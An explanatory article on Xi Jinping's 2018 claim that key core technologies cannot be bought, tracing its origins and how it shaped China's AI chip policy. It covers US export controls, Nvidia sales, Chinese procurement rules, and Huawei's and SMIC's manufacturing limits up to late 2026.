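# Xi Jinping's "core technologies cannot be bought" and China's self-reliance in AI

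## What did Xi Jinping say in 2018, and where did the idea come from?

The Chinese Communist Party has long aimed for technological self-reliance, the ability to develop and make essential technology without depending on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. This need not mean closing the economy. Xi Jinping, the Party's leader since 2012 and China's president since 2013, gave the aim its best-known wording on 28 May 2018. He told the country's leading scientists and engineers that China could not get "key core technologies" by asking, buying or begging. The Party uses that term (关键核心技术) for technologies that an industry or national security depends on and that foreigners may control.

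Xi spoke about artificial intelligence in similar terms that October, and he repeated the line in March 2026. In AI, the argument is mostly about AI chips, the processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. A country's stock of these chips largely determines its compute, the total calculating capacity available for that work. Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China through export controls, which ban or require a license for the sale of specified goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. Models can cross borders more easily because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

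### The sentence and its translations

Xi's sentence in Chinese was: 实践反复告诉我们,关键核心技术是要不来、买不来、讨不来的。 It means that experience has repeatedly taught us that key core technologies cannot be obtained by asking for or demanding them (要), buying them (买) or begging for them (讨). The 不来 after each verb means that the action cannot obtain the thing. Xi does not qualify the claim here or mention who is refusing to sell.

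The official English translation, Xi's *Make China a Global Center for Science and Innovation* (2021), is as categorical as the Chinese: China "cannot ask for, buy, or beg for core technologies in key fields". The official translators added "from other countries", which the Chinese only implies. Xi's *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (2021), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, hedges all three verbs. In this version, China may find core technologies missing or impossible to purchase when it needs them, and they are "not always available on demand".

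DigiChina's wording means that supply is unreliable, and one interrupted delivery is enough to confirm it. The flat wording means that China cannot buy core technologies at all, so it is false if any foreign company sells China one. If it referred to products such as chips, it would already have been false in 2018, since China had imported roughly $260 billion worth of chips the year before. But Xi's word was technology (技术), which more naturally means the ability to design and make chips, and China could buy billions of chips without finding anyone willing to sell it that ability.

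### The argument around it

Xi spoke at the joint opening of the biennial meetings of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which ran in Beijing from 28 May to 1 June, according to Wang's *Focus on Innovation* (2018). More than 1,300 academicians attended, 58 of them from other countries, as Hu reported in *Xi calls for breakthrough in technology* (2018).

Xi began his case by saying that China's basic research was poor and that companies neglected it. He named bottlenecks in machine tools, high-end chips, basic software and hardware, development platforms, basic algorithms, components and materials. He said that others still controlled China's key core technologies and that this had not fundamentally changed. Two items on the list, chips and algorithms, are the main technical ingredients of AI, although Xi was speaking about technology in general.

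The famous sentence comes in the second of five recommendations, on independent innovation (自主创新, also translated "indigenous innovation"), the policy of building China's capacity to invent and own technology. In the next sentence, Xi concludes that China can fundamentally guarantee its economic security, its defence and its security in other fields only by holding key core technologies in its own hands. This follows from DigiChina's weaker reading of the famous sentence as well as from the categorical one. Even if foreign companies are willing to sell now, their governments can later stop them, so buying from them cannot guarantee China's security.

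Xi then asked for elite forces and strategic planning wherever others had China 卡脖子, literally "by the neck". The usual English term is "chokepoint", meaning an input with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can halt others' production. Translators also disagreed over this phrase. DigiChina chose "bottleneck sectors", while the official English text has only "specific problems that have hindered us", which omits the idea that other countries are holding China back.

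Xi's stated position was self-reliance without autarky, which the famous sentence doesn't convey on its own. Under his fourth recommendation, he told the academicians that independent innovation happens in an open environment and that China must never pursue it behind closed doors. He wanted more international projects, full use of the world's innovation resources, and a decisive role for the market in allocating resources for innovation. How far policy has followed this part of the speech is a separate question.

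### What the public could read in 2018

The line was public on the day Xi spoke. The *People's Daily* website posted it on 28 May 2018 as the fourth in a list of "Golden Quotations", which the Indian research centre CCAS translated in *CHINA-LEADERSHIP; XI JINPING ON SCIENCE AND TECHNOLOGY*. When the Party journal *Qiushi* printed the speech in March 2021, DigiChina described it as previously unreleased, but that is true at most of the long text.

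Other coverage was less complete. Hu's English report of 29 May has the passage on openness but not the line. A bilingual summary from the state news agency Xinhua, China Daily's *习近平:抢占先机迎难而上 建设世界科技强国* (2018), also has the openness passage without the line, though it includes the chokepoint passage, translated with the phrase "stranglehold problems". *“鼎新”带动“革故” 创新决胜未来*, by Xinhua's reporters 余, 白 and colleagues (2018), collected scientists' reactions and opened with a neighbouring sentence, on self-reliance as the footing on which the Chinese nation stands. So readers relying on English-language state media in May 2018 could easily have missed the line, even though it was easy to find in Chinese.

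*Qiushi* was probably not the first to print the longer text. The official English version comes from the third volume of *Xi Jinping: The Governance of China*, whose Chinese edition dates from June 2020. *Qiushi* also printed only part of the speech, according to a note at the end of the text. Some of the rest is in *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a collection of Xi's remarks that a municipal Party study office assembled. There Xi also lists successes, including a supercomputer running on Chinese chips and a Chinese-designed deep-learning chip already in commercial use, so the speech he gave was less gloomy than the *Qiushi* version.

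### The ZTE case

When Xi spoke, ZTE had been cut off from its American suppliers for six weeks. ZTE, one of China's largest technology companies, makes phones and telecommunications equipment. In March 2017 it had agreed to plead guilty to shipping American equipment to Iran in breach of US sanctions, and had accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, $300 million of which was suspended. The US Commerce Department had also suspended a seven-year ban on American supplies to the company. It activated the ban on 16 April 2018, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible and had paid them their full bonuses.

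ZTE could not operate without American parts and software, including Qualcomm's processors and Google's version of Android. On 9 May it announced that its main operations had ceased. Four days later President Donald Trump wrote that he and Xi were working to get the company back into business, and later said that Xi had asked him to look into it. The Commerce Department announced a settlement on 7 June. ZTE would pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow against future breaches, replace its board and senior managers, and accept a department-chosen compliance team for ten years. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, after ZTE had deposited the escrow money, and supply resumed.

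The ZTE case is good evidence that bought components carry a risk that is not reflected in their price. A foreign government stopped a company with tens of thousands of employees in a little over three weeks by cutting off its supplies. The case is much weaker evidence for Xi's unqualified claim that core technologies cannot be obtained by buying or asking. Washington acted against one company for breaking a settlement, and other Chinese companies went on buying the same parts. ZTE then got its supplies back by paying, after Xi had asked. The case also has little to do with buying know-how, because ZTE had lost finished parts and software.

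### Earlier versions, 2013 to 2018

It would be natural to read the speech as a response to ZTE, and the timing surely sharpened it. But Xi had been making the same point for five years. The compilation has these versions, among others:

| Date | Audience or place | What Xi said |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2013 | Scientists in China's national political advisory body | Money cannot buy core technology, least of all defence technology |
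| 17 July 2013 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | China cannot buy real core technology |
| 30 September 2013 | Study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership | China cannot buy key technology |
| 5 November 2013 | National University of Defense Technology | Money cannot buy real core technology, and imported weapons are unreliable |
| 23–24 May 2014 | Shanghai, on airliners | China must reverse the logic that buying beats building and renting beats buying |
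| 15 February 2015 | A Chinese Academy of Sciences optics institute in Xi'an | Begging for alms will not bring core technology |
| 19 April 2016 | Symposium on cybersecurity and IT | Neither market access nor money will obtain core technology |
| 24 April 2018 | Three Gorges Dam | Begging for alms will not bring core technology |

Xi visited the dam eight days after the ZTE ban, so only his remarks from 2013 to 2016 can show that the idea is older than the ban. Those remarks also predate the American controls on AI chips by at least six years. According to the compilation, Xi had already stated the conclusion of the 2018 speech in nearly the same words in March 2013, and again before the two academies in June 2014. He said that only core technology in China's own hands can fundamentally guarantee its security.

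The early remarks are also more informative than the slogan, because Xi gave two quite different reasons for his view. In March 2013 he said that everyone had wanted to sell China technology when it was weak, but that nobody did now that it had developed, for fear that it would grow big and strong. In September 2013 he blamed China's own habits, saying that companies imported technology, neglected to absorb it, fell behind and imported again. By that explanation, sellers may be willing, but China cannot buy the capacity to produce the next generation of technology. Both reasons lead to independent innovation, but they need different evidence. Refusals to sell and export bans are relevant to the first, while the second depends on what Chinese companies did with the technology they bought.

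Xi came closest to setting limits on this claim in April 2016. He rejected the older policy of trading access to China's market for foreign technology, but he also criticised people who wanted to close China off and start from scratch. He asked officials to sort technologies into four groups: those China could import if they were secure and controllable, those it could import, absorb and improve on, those it could develop with foreign partners, and those it had to develop alone. Only the last group fits his 2018 statement that core technologies cannot be bought. But he defined core technologies as basic and general-purpose technologies, "asymmetric" ones that give China a special advantage, and frontier or disruptive ones, which is broad enough for officials to put almost any technology in the last group.

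Xi's tone was harder by April 2018. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018) describes a speech of 20 April, four days after the ZTE ban, in which Xi called core technologies important instruments of the state. All seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee attended. At the Three Gorges on 24 April, he praised the dam as a work of self-reliance, although China had bought its first turbines from two foreign consortia. The 1997 contracts required the consortia to share their designs with Chinese manufacturers, which then built many of the later units. In Wuhan on 26 April, Xi visited a memory-chip maker, compared chips to the heart, and told a fibre-optics company that China should drop its illusions and rely on itself.

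### The 2006 plan and the nuclear programme

The line dates back to at least 2006, under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. That year China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the National Medium- and Long-Term Plan for science and technology, which set policy up to 2020. Its section on guiding principles includes the sentence 真正的核心技术是买不来的, "real core technology cannot be bought". In March 2013 Xi told scientists to carry out the plan, and that July he repeated the sentence word for word at the Academy of Sciences. The State Council had limited the claim to key fields that affect national security and the lifelines of the economy. Xi's 2018 sentence limits it only with the words "key core".

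The plan made independent innovation the national strategy. By 2020, China was to spend at least 2.5% of its GDP on research and development and cut its dependence on foreign technology below 30%. The plan also included sixteen major projects, covering areas such as high-end general-purpose chips and chipmaking equipment. The State Council defined independent innovation as original invention, the combination of existing technologies, and "re-innovation" based on imported technology that China had absorbed. The plan therefore directed Chinese companies to keep buying technology and improving it, even though it declared that core technology could not be bought. Foreign companies noticed the inclusion of re-innovation. James McGregor wrote in *China's Drive for 'Indigenous Innovation'* (2010), a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, that many of them saw the plan as a blueprint for technology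 theft.

In Wuhan in April 2018, Xi himself cited an older example as proof, "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星), the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. He said the Chinese had tightened their belts and done it themselves under a foreign blockade, because socialism could concentrate resources on great tasks. The Party calls this method the whole-nation system (举国体制), in which the state concentrates money, institutions and firms on a chosen technical goal.

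History supports much of Xi's claim. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a prototype atomic bomb, but in June 1959 it refused to deliver it. In the summer of 1960, as the two countries' Communist parties quarrelled, it withdrew about 1,400 specialists within weeks and cancelled hundreds of contracts and projects. China still tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970. Chinese officials of Xi's generation remember the Soviet withdrawal, so they need little persuading that a foreign supplier can leave in the middle of a project.

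But the programme began with Soviet help. Before the break, the Soviet Union supplied a research reactor, missiles for Chinese engineers to copy, and much of the design and equipment for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. China got a great deal by asking, and then finished the work alone. The comparison with chips is also looser than Xi suggested. A state that wants a deterrent needs a modest number of working devices and will pay almost anything for them. A chipmaker has to make millions of chips at a price customers will pay, and do it again with a better design a year or two later, against competitors who can buy the best tools in the world.

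Scholars call the outlook behind both the bomb and the 2018 speech techno-nationalism. It is the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own command of technology, so the state should promote and protect it. In *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994), a study of Japan, the political scientist Richard Samuels identified three tasks for such a country: bringing technology under its own control, spreading it through the economy and nurturing the companies that use it. In his account, Japan did this largely by licensing foreign technology and learning from it, so techno-nationalists need not believe that technology cannot be bought. In China the outlook came out of the weapons laboratories. Evan Feigenbaum's *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003) traces how veterans of the strategic weapons programme carried it into civilian policy. In March 1986 four of those scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping,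 then China's paramount leader, urging him not to let the country fall behind in high technology. The state research programme that followed, known as 863 after the year and month of the letter, covered information technology and automation as well as lasers and space.

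## How did the line become policy for AI under US export controls?

Xi applied the argument of his May 2018 speech to AI within five months. On 13 July he chaired the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, the Party body that steers economic policy. The commission conceded that China was still far behind the world's best in core technologies. It called for a mechanism, under the Party's central leadership, that would use the strengths of the socialist system to catch up, as Cao reported in *Breakthroughs in core technologies called imperative* (2018). It also wanted scientists and entrepreneurs to take the initiative, and universities to work more with foreign partners. China has struggled ever since to combine central control with initiative from below in its chip policy.

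On 31 October 2018, Xi applied the line to AI at one of the Politburo's regular study sessions, where an academic lectures and Xi then gives instructions. He told the members to ensure that the key core technologies of AI were firmly in China's own hands. A State Council plan from July 2017 already called for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Xi emphasized Chinese ownership of the technology. Almost any Chinese company could still buy Nvidia's best AI chips at the time, so his instruction was a precaution in case sales were later refused.

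### From the Politburo to the Five-Year Plan

The Politburo returned to AI on 25 April 2025, about two weeks after Washington had stopped sales of the H20, the best AI chip that Nvidia could still legally sell in China. Xi was now more specific, telling officials to face up to the gaps, concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, and build a system of AI hardware and software that was "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控). He also wanted them to put practical applications first, which takes less compute than training the largest models.

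The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) turned this into a programme. The Party's Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the plan in October 2025, and the national legislature approved the plan in March 2026. The recommendations call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Xi had listed four of these six as bottlenecks in 2018. A separate passage on AI calls for breakthroughs in theory and core technology, a better supply of compute, algorithms and data, and the use of AI throughout industry and public services. The Central Committee also wanted the government to buy more products of independent innovation.

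Xi's wording shifted slightly as the legislature met. On 6 March 2026 he told members of the national political advisory body that China now had to do more to solve "strategic shortages" and the problem of what it could not request, buy or beg for, according to China News Service. He added that China could not cover every field of science and technology and had to choose. In 2018 he had said that no key core technology could be requested, bought or begged for, but here he applied the same three verbs to one group of problems that deserves priority, which leaves room for China to keep buying other things. Many of his listeners worked in medicine and social welfare, so he was probably not thinking only of chips.

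Xi did not lower his ambition when he addressed the two academies again on 8 July 2026. He called for faster progress towards self-reliance and for China to become a leading country in science and technology by 2035, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for advancing sci-tech innovation* (2026).

### What a leader's formula does

Xi's sentences have several uses in the Chinese system, the simplest of which is teaching. Party members have to study his remarks, and state media keep them in circulation. People's Daily Online's *Xi's commitment to the people* (2026) repeated the 2018 sentence that August, without the narrower wording of March. Officials also use his sentences to rank their priorities, since ministries and provinces write their plans to match his language and compete for money on that basis.

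Xi's line also protects officials who spend public money on domestic technology. An official who loses money on a chip plant can say that the project served a national priority, while one who buys foreign chips has to justify the purchase. This makes domestic projects easier to start, but it also makes it harder to stop the bad ones.

None of this is evidence that the policy works, because officials would repeat the formula whether China was catching up or falling behind. People's Daily Online lists bearings for tunnelling machines and laser components as successes, but it gives no figures for its claim about chips, that domestic "ecosystems are evolving faster". The formula did not start the spending either, because the largest chip fund was set up four years before the 2018 speech.

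### The money

Most of the policy instruments operate within the whole-nation system. In September 2022 a Party reform commission under Xi approved guidelines for applying a "new" version of this system to key core technologies, and in March 2023 the Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct the work. Party leaders choose the targets, and ministries divide them into tasks, which they assign or put out to competition. State laboratories, universities and companies do the research, with state funds and banks supplying much of the capital. Public bodies then buy the early products, which helps chipmakers improve by letting them produce in volume for customers who report faults.

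The main source of capital is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It has raised money three times:

- 138.7 billion yuan in 2014
- about 204 billion yuan in 2019
- 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) in May 2024, roughly a third of it from the six largest state-owned banks

The fund buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants, so it can recover its money if they succeed. Local governments often invest alongside it. In January 2025 the third fund and a partner set up a separate AI fund of about 60 billion yuan.

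Some of this money was badly spent. Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC) set out in 2017 to build a 128-billion-yuan plant for advanced chips, and hired a former senior executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. HSMC ran out of money, and the district government took it over in November 2020, before production began. That month Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed chip group that had borrowed heavily to buy other companies, defaulted on a bond. In October, China's state planning agency had complained that companies with no experience, technology or talent were rushing into chips.

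Corruption came to light later. In the summer of 2022 Party investigators opened cases against the Big Fund's general manager, Ding Wenwu, and several people who had worked for its management company. In May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a suspended death sentence for crimes that included embezzling state property worth 470 million yuan.

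These cases show that a leader's decision to prioritize a technology does little to stop local officials from backing companies that cannot make what they promise. But they do not mean that the funds failed overall. The Big Fund also backed SMIC and YMTC, China's leading makers of processors and flash memory, and it publishes too little for outsiders to calculate its return.

Local governments and investors similarly rushed to build hundreds of data centres for AI. Chinese media estimated that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle, *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025. Xi complained that July, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

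### Guaranteed customers

Subsidised chips still need buyers, and the government has increasingly provided them by ordering state organisations to use Chinese technology. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that the body overseeing centrally owned state companies had told them in 2022 to replace foreign office and business software by 2027. In December 2023 a state testing centre published a list of approved processors for government computers, all of them Chinese. Since January 2026, goods made in China have had a 20% price advantage in the evaluation of government tenders. The advantage also applies to goods that foreign companies make in China, so it favours local production more than Chinese ownership.

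Reuters reported the strictest rule in November 2025. Officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Some local governments also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that ran on Chinese chips, which use more power for the same work. The next month Reuters reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers.

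These orders give Chinese manufacturers the volume they need to improve. But the data centres have to take whatever chips those manufacturers can supply, and the manufacturers face less pressure because their customers cannot buy elsewhere.

### What Washington denied and allowed

Over the same years the United States changed its mind repeatedly about what China could have.

| Date | What Washington did | Effect on Chinese buyers |
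|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Restricted chips that combined high calculating speed with fast links to other chips, along with advanced chipmaking tools | Lost Nvidia's A100 and H100; Nvidia offered the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| 17 October 2023 | Dropped the test of link speed and added a limit on performance for a chip's size | Lost the A800 and H800; Nvidia designed the much slower H20 |
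| 2 December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted 140 more companies and other bodies | Lost a component for Chinese AI chips; kept the H20 |
| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20 | Lost the H20 |
| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue | Could order the H20 again |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Agreed to consider licenses for the H200 case by case, with a 25% charge | Could order the H200; Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits |
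| 19 November 2026 | Required licenses for chips bound for foreign data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of compute | Faced the loss of large-scale rental abroad |

In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, albeit "in fits and starts". The H200 decision is a large exception. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, which Washington banned in 2022, and has more memory. So in January 2026 the United States offered China a better chip than the one it had refused three years earlier, although by then Nvidia was selling a newer generation to everyone else. Washington was mostly trying to keep China some distance behind, and for much of the period it let Chinese companies buy some chips.

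### When Beijing said no

Beijing then turned down much of what Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied this. Bloomberg reported that in August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told the largest internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

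China also resisted imports of the H200. Reuters reported that in January 2026, as the American licensing policy took effect, Chinese customs officials told agents that the chip could not enter the country. By July, more Chinese buyers had American licenses but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

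Xi's 2018 statement that core technologies "cannot be bought" is about what China can get from others, while the instructions of 2025 and 2026 are about what Chinese companies may accept. If Beijing blocks a sale that Washington has licensed, the missing chips are not evidence for Xi's claim, so low Nvidia sales in China after July 2025 do not prove that the United States refused to sell.

But Xi's older worry about being cut off was still a reason to limit purchases, and Nvidia's lobbying strengthened that worry. Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, argued in Washington that sales would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology, and Xi had been warning against such reliance since 2013. Beijing may also have held back to protect the market for Chinese chips or to gain leverage in trade talks. All three motives would produce the same instructions, so it is impossible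 to tell from the instructions alone which mattered most.

### What Chinese companies can buy in late 2026

Beijing relaxed its block on the H200 in August 2026, approving the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. Each company's American license reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Those chips had to go to Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

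Stan noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China. But with both governments willing, Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion in a single quarter of licensed chips from Hopper, the advanced generation that includes the H200. This was only about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in worldwide data-centre revenue, but nearly fifty times its H20 sales in the same quarter of 2025.

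The trade lasted about three months. On 17 November Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecasts (Caixin, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026). Washington had not withdrawn its approval, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). As of December 2026, a Chinese company can in principle get permission from both governments to buy an H200, but Nvidia will not supply it.

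The main legal alternative is the RTX Pro 5500, a card for professional workstations that industry executives expected to fall outside the American controls. AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others in September how many they wanted, and told some companies that it intended to approve the purchases. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then ordered 3 million cards for $35 billion, despite warnings that suppliers could fill only about a tenth of the orders. Buyers may have inflated their orders because they expected rationing. Even so, China's largest internet companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, including workstation cards,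 after a year of official discouragement.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips remain banned, but some have reached Chinese companies. American officials feared that Chinese firms had bought them through overseas subsidiaries, and issued guidance to close that loophole, Stanciuc reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026). By November, a rack of B300s, a Blackwell model, cost $2.8 million on the black market, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026).

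Resale inside China also gets around the controls. Reuters reporters examined 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips through little-known Chinese suppliers (*Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). One buyer, Northwestern Polytechnical University, does military research and has been on the American blacklist since 2001. It paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s in October. Purchases this small are not enough to train a leading model, but they show that even a blacklisted university could get restricted chips.

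Renting offered far more compute, because Chinese companies could legally use banned chips in data centres abroad. The rule of 19 November is meant to end large-scale renting. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies more compute than roughly 760 H200s provide. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a license, as Morrison Foerster explains. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for diversion, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where they were warm in public but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness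 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

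## How much of its AI technology does China now make for itself?

Now that Nvidia has stopped shipping its advanced chips to China and Washington has limited renting them abroad, Chinese companies depend more on what China can make. China designs its own AI chips, and its best models are only months behind the best American ones on the market. Manufacturing is its weak point. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip company, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. About a third of Huawei's chips will contain foreign memory.

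| Layer | What it does | Leading Chinese supplier | Foreign supplier it would replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Lays out the circuits | Huawei | Nvidia (US) |
| Fabrication | Builds the circuits on silicon wafers | SMIC | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Lithography | Projects the circuit patterns onto the wafer | SMEE | ASML (Netherlands) |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Holds data beside the processor and feeds it in quickly | CXMT | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
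| Programming software | Turns developers' code into instructions for the chip | Huawei (CANN) | Nvidia (CUDA) |
| Models | Do the work that users see | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (US) |

### Chips and the factories that make them

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI made this comparison using 8-bit numbers. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a comparison is fair only at the same length. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* rates one version of the 950 higher, between the H100 and the H200. But the 950 is fastest with 4-bit numbers, which those older Nvidia chips do not support.

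Nvidia's B300 does support them, and it is nearly seven times as fast as the 950. If the better version of the 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and the B300 costs $40,000, the B300 is about 3.4 times as fast per dollar. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

The 950 also has weaker specifications than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that this apparent step backwards happened because Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in volume. A teardown of the 910C supports this explanation, as it found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had got round American controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.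 TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire.

The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and Huawei shrank each of its two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so a factory with an immature process has to discard a larger share of them. The smaller chip is therefore probably one of the compromises Huawei made to move production to China.

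SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects this ratio to persist through 2030 because both companies will improve. SMIC has more room to increase volume. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers. For now, SMIC's factories limit the quality of Huawei's chips more than the quantity.

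### Lithography and other tools

SMIC cannot match TSMC's transistor density because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which TSMC uses to print circuits and only ASML sells. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a longer wavelength, and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines. Each extra exposure takes time, costs money and can introduce errors.

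SMEE, the main Chinese maker of lithography machines, is still well behind ASML even in DUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to matter until after 2030. China still buys large numbers of ASML's older machines, and accounted for about a third of ASML's system sales in 2025.

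Huawei hopes to avoid the problem by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of coarser transistors then take up the space of one. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors for its area and uses 41% less power. An AI chip is much harder to fold because it is larger and gives off far more heat. The first folded Ascend is not due until 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack much denser circuits in 2028.

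This workaround avoids one foreign machine but depends on others. Folding requires tools that join two wafers or dies very precisely, and the leading suppliers are Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria. The United States does not restrict most of these tools, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese buyers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Chinese companies are working on substitutes, and Naura presented a bonding machine in March 2026. If Washington and its allies restricted bonding tools too, Huawei's plan for the 2030s would be in trouble.

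### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest bottleneck in 2026. It consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor, so data can travel over thousands of short wires. Without it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. CXMT has only begun to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity, and its versions are about two generations behind the best Korean ones.

Huawei got through 2025 largely on foreign stock. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks before American restrictions on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. Its median estimate for Huawei's production in 2026 divides 1.5 million chips by where their memory comes from:

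- 750,000 chips with slower, ordinary memory, which CXMT could supply
- 430,000 older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM
- 240,000 of the better 950s with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 of the better 950s with smuggled HBM

Chips with foreign memory are about a third of the units but provide over 40% of the compute, because the 910C has a higher rated speed. Epoch AI inferred the smuggled quantities from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, and calls its estimate "highly speculative." The total is better supported, because *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million chips.

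SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Based on that forecast, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory, counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei, to shrink from 73 times to 11 times over two years.

### Can numbers and electricity make up for weak chips?

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that it has deployed more than 1,000 clusters of 910Cs. The standard version, the CloudMatrix 384, connects 384 chips. It reaches about 300 petaflops with 16-bit numbers (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), compared with 180 for the competing Nvidia GB200 system of 72 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new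 AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, it needs 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the Nvidia system, or 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which first made this comparison, put the ratio at 2.5.

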